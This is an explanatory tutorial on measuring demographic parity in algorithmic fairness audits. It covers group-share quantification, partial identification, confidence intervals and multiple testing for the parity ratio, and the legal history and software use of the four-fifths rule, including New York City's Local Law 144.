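A simple correction can estimate a group's share accurately even when many individual labels are wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 40% of approved applicants as B. In the auxiliary sample, it gave that label to 80% of B's approved members and 20% of A's. If B's true share of approved applicants is p, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.40, so p is one third. SLD, the method Fabris and colleagues recommend, makes a similar adjustment repeatedly. It calculates each person's probability of belonging to B, takes the average as B's new share,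 updates the probabilities to fit that share, and continues until the share stops changing.

They made more than 700,000 estimates on three datasets: Adult (US census respondents, by sex), Compas (criminal defendants, by race) and CreditCard (customers of a Taiwanese bank, by sex). Five sets of experiments varied the size or composition of the training, auxiliary and test data. The table gives average errors in the estimated gap, in percentage points, for three of the five sets of experiments.

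| What changed | Dataset | Thresholded | Weighted | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares in the test data | Adult | 38.2 | 29.9 | 5.5 |
| | Compas | 54.1 | 33.7 | 16.9 |
| | CreditCard | 34.5 | 32.5 | 19.0 |
| Group shares in the auxiliary sample | Adult | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.1 |
| | Compas | 49.8 | 26.4 | 16.0 |
| | CreditCard | 42.9 | 20.4 | 17.1 |
| Only the auxiliary sample's size | Adult | 12.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
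| | Compas | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| | CreditCard | 17.7 | 1.6 | 5.3 |

SLD was the most accurate of the three when group shares differed between the auxiliary and test data. When they didn't, the weighted estimator was more accurate than SLD, and so was reusing the auxiliary sample's group shares, which gave errors of 1.3, 2.9 and 1.6 points. The experiments also suited SLD, because they changed the number of people in each group but not their characteristics, which is the kind of change SLD corrects for. Even so, its errors on Compas and CreditCard were 16 to 19 points, larger than the lender's entire gap of 12.5 points.

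Quantification may reduce the temptation to label individuals. BISG began as a way to measure population differences in health care, but was later used to identify individual borrowers who might be eligible for settlements. One correction that Fabris and colleagues tested greatly improved the estimated group shares but did not improve the individual labels, which could be worse than random guesses under large shifts.

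### A range instead of a value

An estimated gap of zero doesn't establish parity. Suppose the lender approved half the applicants in each neighbourhood, with approval rates of 55% for A and 30% for B in North, and 65% for A and 40% for B in South. The thresholded and weighted estimates of the gap would both be zero, but the true gap would be 20.8 points. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that parity between estimated groups does not in general imply parity between the real ones. For rankings, *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) constructs a perfectly fair process and a maximally unfair one that produce identical scores and estimated groups.

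Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate every gap that is consistent with the data, an approach called partial identification. In each neighbourhood, the number of approved members of B can't exceed the number of approvals or the number of B's members, and it can't be lower than the number of approvals minus the number of A's members. In the original example, this allows 0 to 100 approved members of B in North and 0 to 185 in South. Group B's selection rate could then be anything from 0% to 71%, with A's falling from 75% to 27.5% as B's rises. The gap could be anywhere from 75 points in A's favour to 44 points in B's favour. More applicants with the same pattern would not narrow this range.

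Better proxies would narrow the range of possible gaps. Suppose surname and address together split the applicants into two lists, one with 580 members of A and 20 of B, and the other with 20 of A and 380 of B. If the lender approved 298 people on the first list and 152 on the second, the gap in approval rates would be between 3.3 and 20 percentage points in A's favour. The range shrinks to a single value if the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the decision.

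Their mortgage study used 14,903 applications from people with incomes up to $100,000, and tried county, income, and both together as proxies for race. All the ranges were wide, and each contained both the true gap and zero. Adding income to county barely helped. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted both race and dose well. The ranges were then narrow enough to show that the dosing model had a lower true positive rate for Asian patients than for others.

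Further assumptions can narrow the range. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) combines the weighted estimator with a linear one, which fits a straight line to the selection rate against the probability of belonging to B. In the lender's case, the rate falls from 53% at a probability of 0.2 to 37% at 0.6, so the line runs from 61% at 0 to 21% at 1, a gap of 40 points. The true gap lies between the two estimates, here 6.7 and 40 points, if the relationship between decision and group among people with the same probability has the same sign as the relationship between decision and probability within each group. Both are negative here, but the auditor would need some group labels or outside knowledge to establish that.

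### When only some people state their group

Asking people which group they belong to avoids proxies, but the people who answer may not be representative of their group. A low response rate does not bias the measured selection rate if those who answer resemble the rest of their group. Bias arises when willingness to answer is related to the decision, for instance because people who expect a refusal fear that the information will count against them. If 80% of A's members answer whatever the decision, but in B 80% of approved members and only 40% of refused members answer, B's selection rate among those who answer will be higher than its true rate.

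| | Approved | Refused | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated group A | 240 | 240 | 50% |
| Stated group B | 120 | 100 | 54.5% |
| Did not answer | 90 | 210 | 30% |

The measured gap is now 4.5 points in B's favour. Weighting the answers to match the correct numbers of approved and refused applicants doesn't help. The rates become 44% for A and 48% for B, because members of B are still under-represented among the refused applicants who answered. Without an assumption about who didn't answer, the 300 missing answers are compatible with any gap from 30 points in A's favour to 33 points in B's.

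Software that assigns groups can create the same problem. The language models in *Who Gets Counted?* sometimes refused to infer race from a voter's name or answered "unknown". The Black voters that one model, Haiku, labelled "unknown" were older on average (55.0 years, against 50.1 for all Black voters), while those it refused to label were younger. Reweighting the labelled voters by race can't correct this bias, because it occurs within a race. Using another program to label the remaining voters reduced the error in the age estimate to about a tenth of a year.

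Missing group data can also affect which method an auditor recommends for making a model fairer. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used US census survey data and hid some or all of the race and sex labels from these methods. The recommended method changed in 37.3% of comparisons. However, rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%, partly because each rerun also drew different data. Tomar kept the true labels for evaluating the methods, so the experiment shows how stable the recommendation is but doesn't test how accurately an auditor with missing labels would measure the gap.

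## The parity ratio and its sampling error

Auditors usually summarise the groups' selection rates in one number. The parity ratio is the lowest group selection rate divided by the highest:

parity ratio = minₐ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) / maxₐ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a).

The parity ratio is 1 if every group has the same selection rate and 0 if the model selects nobody from one group but some people from another. If the model selects nobody at all, the ratio is undefined. Fairlearn calculates both this ratio and the difference between the highest and lowest rates. For the lender, which approves 50% of group A and 37.5% of group B, the ratio is 0.75 and the difference is 12.5 percentage points.

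### Ratio and difference

If h is the highest group selection rate and d is the difference between the highest and lowest rates, the parity ratio is 1 − d/h. The same difference therefore gives a lower ratio when selection rates are low.

| Highest rate | Lowest rate | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1 point | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 7.5% | 12.5 points | 0.375 | 0.86 |
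| 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 points | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 98% | 1 point | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 0.875 | 0 |

Many auditors compare the ratio with 0.8, a threshold from US employment guidelines. This threshold allows a difference of 1 percentage point when the highest rate is 5%, and 10 points when it is 50%. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, treat the threshold as a difference of 20 points, which is correct only if the highest rate is 100%. The lender passes their version because its difference is 12.5 points, but it fails the original threshold because its ratio is 0.75.

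If a model selects at least 80% of every group, the ratio of selection rates can't be below 0.8, because no group's rate exceeds 100%. A lender could approve everyone in group A, refuse 20% of group B, and still meet the 0.8 threshold.

The ratio compares the groups' chances of selection. With hiring rates of 2% and 1%, the ratio is 0.5, and someone from the less successful group needs twice as many applications, on average, to get a job. The difference is better for counting the people affected. At group A's approval rate, the lender would have approved 50 more members of group B (12.5% of 400). You can't calculate either number from the other, so an audit report should give the rates themselves.

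### Approvals, refusals and burdens

The lender refuses 50% of group A and 62.5% of group B, so the ratio of refusal rates is exactly 0.80. The same decisions therefore meet the 0.8 threshold if an auditor applies it to refusals but miss it if the auditor applies it to approvals.

The difference doesn't have this problem, since it is 12.5 points for both outcomes. The odds ratio, which compares approvals per refusal in the two groups, doesn't have it either. It is (150/250) / (300/300) = 0.6 for approvals and 1/0.6 for refusals, so switching the outcome only inverts it. Auditors normally compute the parity ratio for the outcome that people want, but when nearly everyone gets that outcome, the refusal rates are more informative. Approval rates of 99% and 98% look almost equal, but members of one group are twice as likely to be refused.

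Selection is sometimes a burden, as when the lender uses another model to choose applicants for a fraud check that delays their loans. If the model selects 5% of group A and 10% of group B, the ratio is 0.5, but the group with the higher selection rate is now the disadvantaged one. The parity ratio never exceeds 1, so the auditor must also report which group has the higher rate. The lender could instead compare the shares of people it did not check, 95% of A and 90% of B, for a ratio of 0.95, which would make the system look almost equal even though it checks group B twice as often.

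### The reference group

Some researchers fix the reference group in advance. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) divides the selection rate of the group presumed disadvantaged by that of the usually favoured group. If the ratio exceeds 1, the presumption was wrong. With several groups, a fixed reference group gives one ratio for each of the other groups.

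Dividing the lowest rate by the highest avoids having to choose a reference group, but it lets a tiny group become the reference. Suppose ten people from a third group also apply, and the lender approves seven of them. The highest rate is now 70%, so the parity ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.375/0.70 = 0.54, although the lender treats groups A and B exactly as before.

Ferrara and colleagues compare each group with everyone outside it. They note that comparing with the whole population instead typically makes little difference, especially for a small group. For a large group, the choice can matter a lot. Group B's rate is 0.375/0.45 = 0.83 times the rate for all applicants, which is above 0.8. The gap is smaller in this comparison because the whole population includes group B. In general, the difference in selection rates shrinks by a fraction equal to the group's share of the population, here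 from 12.5 points to 12.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 7.5.

### More than two outcomes

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes. A lender might offer loans at a standard or a higher interest rate:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loan at the standard rate | 40% | 20% |
| Loan at the higher rate | 10% | 30% |
| Refused | 50% | 50% |

The approval rates are equal, so the parity ratio for approvals is 1. However, members of group B are half as likely to get the standard rate. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, use a definition that covers every outcome k:

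Demographic parity requires that every group receive each predicted outcome at the same rate: P(Ŷ = k | A = a) = P(Ŷ = k | A = b) for all outcomes k and all groups a and b.

Their measure is the largest difference across all outcomes and pairs of groups, which is 20 points in this example. They compared it with the common shortcut of choosing one outcome and merging the rest. Using the Adult census data, they trained a model to predict which of three income and education classes a person belonged to, then measured parity between men and women. The full measure was 0.32. The shortcut gave 0.05 for low income and low education, 0.32 for low income and high education, and 0.27 for high income. An auditor using the shortcut can still find the largest difference by testing each class in turn, but would miss most of it by testing only the class with low income and low education.

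### Dependence on the cut-off

A small change in the cut-off can change the parity ratio from 1 to 0. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two people in one group have scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and two people in another have scores of 0.45 and 0.65. With a cut-off of 0.5, one person in each group is selected, so the ratio is 1. If the cut-off rises to 0.6, only the person with a score of 0.65 is selected, and the ratio falls to 0.

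| Cut-off | First group selected | Second group selected | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 100% | 50 points | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% | 50 points | 0 |

An auditor who looked only at the usual cut-off of 0.5 would report exact parity. Han and colleagues found a similar case in US census data, where a model that predicts income had a difference close to zero although its scores were distributed differently for men and women. Such a result may not hold when the cut-off changes, and organisations often change theirs. A college, for example, may lower its cut-off if it has more places or fewer applicants than the year before.

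Comparing average scores avoids choosing a cut-off but can also hide a disparity. In another of their examples, the five people in one group score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and the six people in the other all score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but at a cut-off of 0.45 the model selects 20% of the first group and 100% of the second.

Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, use the name strong demographic parity for the stricter condition of equal selection rates at every cut-off. Researchers have proposed several measures of how far a model departs from it:

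- The largest difference in selection rates at any cut-off. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, define parity as the case in which this is zero.
- The average difference over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues call it ABCC, because it equals the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves.
- The area between the groups' probability density curves, or ABPC, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap.
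- Distance covariance, which Lee and colleagues use because it also works for continuous attributes such as age. They use another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, to compare score distributions between groups.

The example with eleven people shows how ABCC differs from a comparison of averages. For cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.5, the first group's selection rate is 80 percentage points lower than the second's. Between 0.5 and 0.9, it is 20 points higher. The difference in average scores is the sum of these gaps, each multiplied by the width of its range of cut-offs, which gives −0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. ABCC ignores the signs of the gaps, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16.

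The same cancellation occurs in real models. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on the Adult data and compared racial groups. The average scores differed by 20.0 points and ABCC was also 20.0 points, so the same group did worse at practically every cut-off. When they retrained it with a penalty on the difference in average scores, that difference fell to 0.8 points, but ABCC fell only to 10.8 points and the selection rates still differed by 14.2 points.

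ABCC gives equal weight to every cut-off, including those that nobody would use. It also depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring the eleven scores would leave everyone's rank unchanged but raise ABCC from 0.16 to 0.18. ABPC doesn't change with the scale, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. If everyone in one group scored 0.240 and everyone in the other scored 0.241, ABPC would be at its maximum of 2. If a lender has one fixed cut-off, only the selection rates at that cut-off affect applicants. The whole distribution matters if the cut-off may change, or if the lender also uses the score to set the interest rate.

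### A confidence interval for the ratio

If an auditor only wants to know how the lender treated these 1,000 applicants, the ratio of 0.75 is exact. Usually the question is how the model treats applicants in general, and another 1,000 applicants would produce a somewhat different ratio. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The following derivation assumes that the applicants are independent of one another:

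1. If a group has n applicants and each has a probability p of approval, the variance of the observed approval rate is p(1 − p)/n.
2. A small change in the rate changes its logarithm by that amount divided by p. The variance of the logarithm is therefore about p(1 − p)/n divided by p², which is (1 − p)/(np). With x approvals among n applicants, the estimate is 1/x − 1/n.
3. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the logarithms of the two rates. The groups are independent, so their variances add up.
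4. The 95% interval for the logarithm is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Exponentiating both ends gives the interval for the ratio.

For the lender, the standard error is

√(1/150 − 1/400 + 1/300 − 1/600) = 0.076.

The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, so the interval for the logarithm runs from −0.437 to −0.138, and the interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 0.87.

Besse and colleagues derive an interval for the ratio directly, without logarithms. For the lender, this gives 0.64 to 0.86, which is almost the same as the logarithmic interval. The logarithm matters more in small samples. If a model selects 2 of 40 people in one group and 20 of 40 in the other, the ratio is 0.1. The direct interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24, although a ratio of selection rates can't be negative. The logarithmic interval runs from 0.025 to 0.40. If the model selects nobody from one group, neither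 formula is usable.

The usual test for equal selection rates divides the difference by its standard error, which it calculates as if both groups had the overall rate of 45%:

z = 0.125 / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/600 + 1/400)) = 3.9.

If the true rates were equal, a difference this large in either direction would occur in about 1 sample in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the lender's gap. But the interval from 0.65 to 0.87 includes 0.8, so the auditor can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below the threshold.

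The conclusion then depends on the null hypothesis. Besse and colleagues propose a test whose null hypothesis is that the ratio is at or below the threshold. The lender can't pass this test with a measured ratio of 0.75. An auditor whose null hypothesis is instead that the ratio is at least 0.8 can't reject it either, because a measured ratio of 0.75 or less would occur about 20% of the time if the true ratio were exactly 0.8.

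Besse and colleagues found almost the same situation when they compared bank customers by origin in the German Credit data. The ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87. They concluded that the data could not show discrimination by the bank, since the ratio was not significantly below 0.8. The data don't show that the bank met the threshold either. The selection rates did differ, since the interval excludes 1. For the COMPAS risk score, they compared white and other defendants among 7,214 people and found a ratio of 0.71, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.74. That sample was large enough to show that the ratio was below 0.8.

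A larger test set narrows the interval. With the same selection rates and group shares, the lender would need about 5,400 applicants for the interval around 0.75 to exclude 0.8. Another sample might give a higher ratio by chance, so the lender would need about 11,000 applicants for an 80% chance of excluding 0.8.

The sampling error also depends on which group the auditor enlarges. As *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) explains, the variance of a gap between two groups is the sum of the groups' variances, so the less precisely measured group contributes most of the error. Adding 600 people to group A, for a total of 1,200, would reduce the standard error of the log ratio from 0.076 to 0.071. Adding only 400 to group B, for a total of 800, would reduce it to 0.061.

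### Very small and very large groups

Even a severe disparity may be impossible to establish when groups are small. *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) compared several tests and found that all were of limited value because they rarely detected real differences.

Ferrara and colleagues calculated how much evidence a test at the 5% level would need to show that a group is disadvantaged. If a model rejects half of all people, at least nine members of a group of ten must be rejected. If the model rejects 90% of all people, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. When each person has a 90% chance of rejection, the probability that all 35 are rejected is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. For a group of ten, the probability is 35%, so it is not unusual for all ten to be rejected.

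The approximations behind the usual intervals are also unreliable for small groups. Ferrara and colleagues sort people by whether they were selected and whether they belong to the group, and switch to a Bayesian method if any of the four resulting categories has fewer than 30 people. The method adds one imaginary person to each category, draws many plausible sets of probabilities for the four categories, and calculates the difference in selection rates for each set. The interval is the middle 95% of these differences. The same draws can provide an interval for the ratio, even if the model selected nobody from the group.

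The paper compared its test with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points on the difference in selection rates, using 20 random splits of the COMPAS data into training and test sets. For one small group, the fixed limit indicated a violation in about half of the splits, while the test found none in any split. This consistency comes partly from low power, because a test that rarely detects disparities in small groups will give the same answer nearly every time.

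In large groups, by contrast, even a very small difference in selection rates can be statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues count any statistically significant difference from zero as a violation of parity. Suppose a lender approves 50% of 600,000 applicants from group A and 49.7% of 400,000 from group B. The difference is significant (z = 2.9), but the ratio is 0.994. A confidence interval is more useful than a test here because it shows that the difference is both real and small.

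### Why many groups exaggerate the disparity

The parity ratio has a further problem when there are many groups. Chance pushes some observed rates up and others down, and the ratio picks out the most extreme rate in each direction. Suppose a model has the same true selection rate of 45% in every group, and an auditor divides 1,000 people into groups of equal size. Approximately, the auditor should expect these results:

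| Number of groups | People in each | Lowest observed rate | Highest observed rate | Lowest / highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 43.7% | 46.3% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 200 | 40.9% | 49.1% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 100 | 37.3% | 52.7% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 50 | 31.9% | 58.1% | 0.55 |

With ten groups, a model that treats every group identically would typically have a lower parity ratio than the lender.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) studied this error for six measures, including the difference between the highest and lowest rates and the ratio of the highest to the lowest (the inverse of the parity ratio). In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups, all six measures overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. The error can also distort comparisons between attributes. For example, a model might seem to treat speakers of 40 languages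 less equally than 15 age groups only because each language has fewer speakers.

Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of the rates across groups, because its error is easy to calculate. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates. They therefore subtract an estimate of the latter:

corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ,

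where K is the number of groups, and pₖ and nₖ are the observed rate and size of group k. If the result is negative, they set it to zero. With ten groups of 100 people and a true rate of 45% in each, the observed variance would be about 0.0025, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 points. The average sampling variance is also about 0.0025, so the corrected variance is close to zero.

A common way to get an interval for the variance is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples, with replacement, from the people in each group and recalculates the variance. This requires a second correction, because the observed rates already contain sampling error and each redraw adds more. It subtracts almost twice as much as the first: 2pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ − pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ² for each group, where pₖ is the group's rate in the redrawn sample.

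Lum and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

| True rates | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 80% | 10 to 90 people | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 10% to 90% | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
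| From 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 people | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the ordinary bootstrap interval never included the correct value, zero. Both methods were also tested on the Adult data, where the smallest of eight age groups made up only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The ordinary intervals suggested clear differences in true positive rates by age and by race, but the corrected ones included zero.

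The variance doesn't identify the disadvantaged group, and it can't be compared with a threshold such as 0.8. An auditor who needs a parity ratio can shuffle the group labels among the applicants many times, recalculating the ratio each time, to see which ratios occur when group membership makes no difference. For ten groups of 100 people, a ratio of 0.71 would be ordinary under those conditions. Leaving out small groups would also stabilise the ratio, but Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise the people in them.

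### Multiple tests

Testing each group separately raises the chance of a false alarm. When there is no disparity, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Fairlearn therefore recommends statistical corrections when auditors examine many groups.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. An auditor who compares every pair among ten groups makes 45 comparisons, so each needs a p-value below 0.05/45 = 0.0011, or a z of about 3.3 instead of 1.96. The lender's z of 3.9 would still be significant. The stricter threshold makes real disparities harder to detect, which is a serious problem for small groups.

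An auditor who tests only the groups with the lowest and highest rates still needs the correction, because finding those groups required looking at all of them. If ten groups of equal size have identical true rates, the z for the two extremes averages about 2.2, which is above the 1.96 threshold. A single chi-squared test of whether all the rates are equal avoids this problem but doesn't show which groups differ.

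The number of tests also grows with comparisons between cut-offs, outcomes and protected attributes, and with each extra model tried on the same test set. Ferrara and colleagues point out that an auditor could hide a real disparity by reporting only the most favourable measure, and urge auditors to report every measure they tested.

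## The four-fifths threshold in law and in audits

Auditors take the 0.8 threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines apply to hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, so the threshold has no official standing in lending. Even in employment, it was only a guide to which cases deserve attention, and the federal government has been withdrawing the Guidelines since June 2026.

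### The 1978 guideline

Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate, but not if it is above 80%. Suppose an employer's model shortlists job applicants at the same rates as the lender approves loans, 50% for group A and 37.5% for group B. The ratio is 0.75, so the agencies would generally treat group B's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

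The word "generally" allows for exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged members of one group from applying. If an employer selects 50% of 5,000 men and 42% of 5,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, but chance is a very unlikely explanation (z = 8.0) and 400 more women would have been selected at the men's rate. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruitment campaign has made the applicants from one group atypical.

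The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* illustrates the small-numbers exception with an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, Black applicants would have had the higher rate, 20% against 18.75%. The agencies called 80% a rule of thumb for finding serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. They preferred it to a significance test as the main measure because such tests often miss large, real differences when few people are selected.

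Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005) traces the 80% figure to a panel that advised California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in the early 1970s. The figure did not come from a calculation, and some panel members favoured 70% while others favoured 90%.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied the four-fifths rule to software. In its example, an algorithm scores a personality test, and 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants advance. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.5. The EEOC added that a ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee that a tool is lawful, and advised employers to ask vendors which standard they used to test for adverse impact.

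### What a plaintiff must prove

The Guidelines interpret Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII can forbid a neutral requirement even when the employer did not intend to discriminate. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

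Congress wrote this kind of claim into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, sets out the steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
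2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The parity ratio measures the size of a disparity, but the plaintiff must also show which practice caused it. Suppose the employer in the example requires a licence, and its model considers only applicants who have one.

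| | Group A | Group B | B's rate / A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with the licence | 540 of 600 (90%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 0.83 |
| Licence holders shortlisted | 300 of 540 (55.6%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.90 |
| All applicants shortlisted | 300 of 600 (50%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 0.75 |

The overall ratio is below 0.8, although the ratios for the licence requirement and the model are both above 0.8. A plaintiff who blames the model would have to explain why most of the gap arises before the model scores anyone. If the parts of a process can't be separated for analysis, the statute allows a plaintiff to challenge the whole process as one practice. This could matter for a model that combines hundreds of features.

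In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion passed a written test at 68% of the white candidates' rate, but the state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the favourable final result was no defence against a claim by candidates who had failed the test.

The ratio doesn't measure whether the employer's practice is justified. An employer usually defends a test by showing that people who score higher do the job better, which requires performance data, and therefore ground-truth labels. To assess an alternative practice, an auditor can run a second model on the same unlabelled applicants and find that its parity ratio is 0.9, but also needs labels to show that it identifies good workers as well as the first model does.

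*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that a ratio below 0.8 does not settle whether a test is unlawful. On a fire department's exam for promotion to captain, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. New Haven discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and candidates who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them. It accepted that the disparity was large enough to start a case, but found no strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative.

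### From guideline to software

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015) turned the rule into a formal criterion in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. They define a dataset as having disparate impact if

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) ≤ 0.8,

where a is the majority group and b the minority group. The formula keeps the number but omits both exceptions, the employer's justification and the alternative practice.

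Their main result links this ratio to how well someone could guess a person's group. Suppose an observer guesses A for everyone the employer shortlists and B for everyone else. The guess is wrong for the 50% of A that the employer rejects and the 37.5% of B that it shortlists. The average of these two error rates, called the balanced error rate, is 43.75%. If group B's selection rate is β, a ratio of 0.8 means that A's rate is 1.25β, so the balanced error rate is

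((1 − 1.25β) + β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8.

With β = 0.375, this comes to 45.3%. The employer's 43.75% is lower, so its decisions predict group membership more accurately than the criterion allows.

The same reasoning can certify a dataset before anyone has built a model. A model's decisions contain no more information about group than the features it uses. If no method can predict group from those features with a balanced error rate of 45.3% or less, no model that uses only those features and selects at least 37.5% of B can have a ratio of 0.8 or below. This test needs features and group membership but no labels. However, an auditor can only try particular prediction methods, and an untried one might reach that error rate.

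Developers of fairness software adopted the formula and often its name. IBM's AIF360 calls the ratio of selection rates "disparate impact". Aequitas, an audit toolkit from the University of Chicago, also applies the threshold to other measures. By default, it counts a group as fairly treated if the ratio of its false positive rate to the reference group's is between 0.8 and 1.25. The 1978 rule covers only selection rates, so it provides no basis for that use.

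Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022; later version by Watkins and Chen, 2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that computer scientists took one part of discrimination law and presented it as the whole. They argue that the metric acquired a moral force that the original rule lacked, and that toolkits spread the potential for harm by coding the rule into their software. In the example, a ratio of 0.75 gave the enforcement agencies a reason to examine the employer's practice. A program that labels 0.75 "unfair" and 0.81 "fair" treats the ratio as the result of that examination. A developer might then discard a job-related test, or adjust a useless one until the ratio reaches 0.81 and keep it. Fairlearn's documentation now warns that people often misapply the rule.

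This is a strong objection to using 0.8 as a verdict, but a fixed threshold is still useful for screening. An organisation that audits 200 models needs some way to decide which to investigate first. If it fixes the threshold in advance, nobody can choose a more lenient one after seeing the results. A threshold on the ratio also keeps the organisation from pursuing tiny gaps that are statistically significant only because the dataset is huge. It should also report a confidence interval, since sampling error alone can move a ratio across 0.8. Even when a model passes, the organisation should still investigate other evidence.

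### New York City's impact ratio

New York City requires a version of this calculation. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

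The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. This ratio is the category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category, so the lowest impact ratio is the parity ratio. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which keeps a tiny group, like the ten extra applicants in the earlier lending example, from distorting the ratio.

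When a tool only scores applicants and leaves the selection to the employer, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a disparity at the cut-off that employers actually use. Suppose 320 of 600 applicants from group A and 180 of 400 from group B score above the median, but the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores. The scoring rates are 53% and 45%, a ratio of 0.84, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio of interview rates could be well below it.

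| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 320 of 600 (53.3%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.84 |
| In the top 100 | 70 of 600 (11.7%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 0.64 |

The employer would publish 0.84, although members of group B are about two-thirds as likely as members of group A to get an interview.

The law sets no minimum for the impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, but rejected applicants could use that ratio as evidence in a lawsuit.

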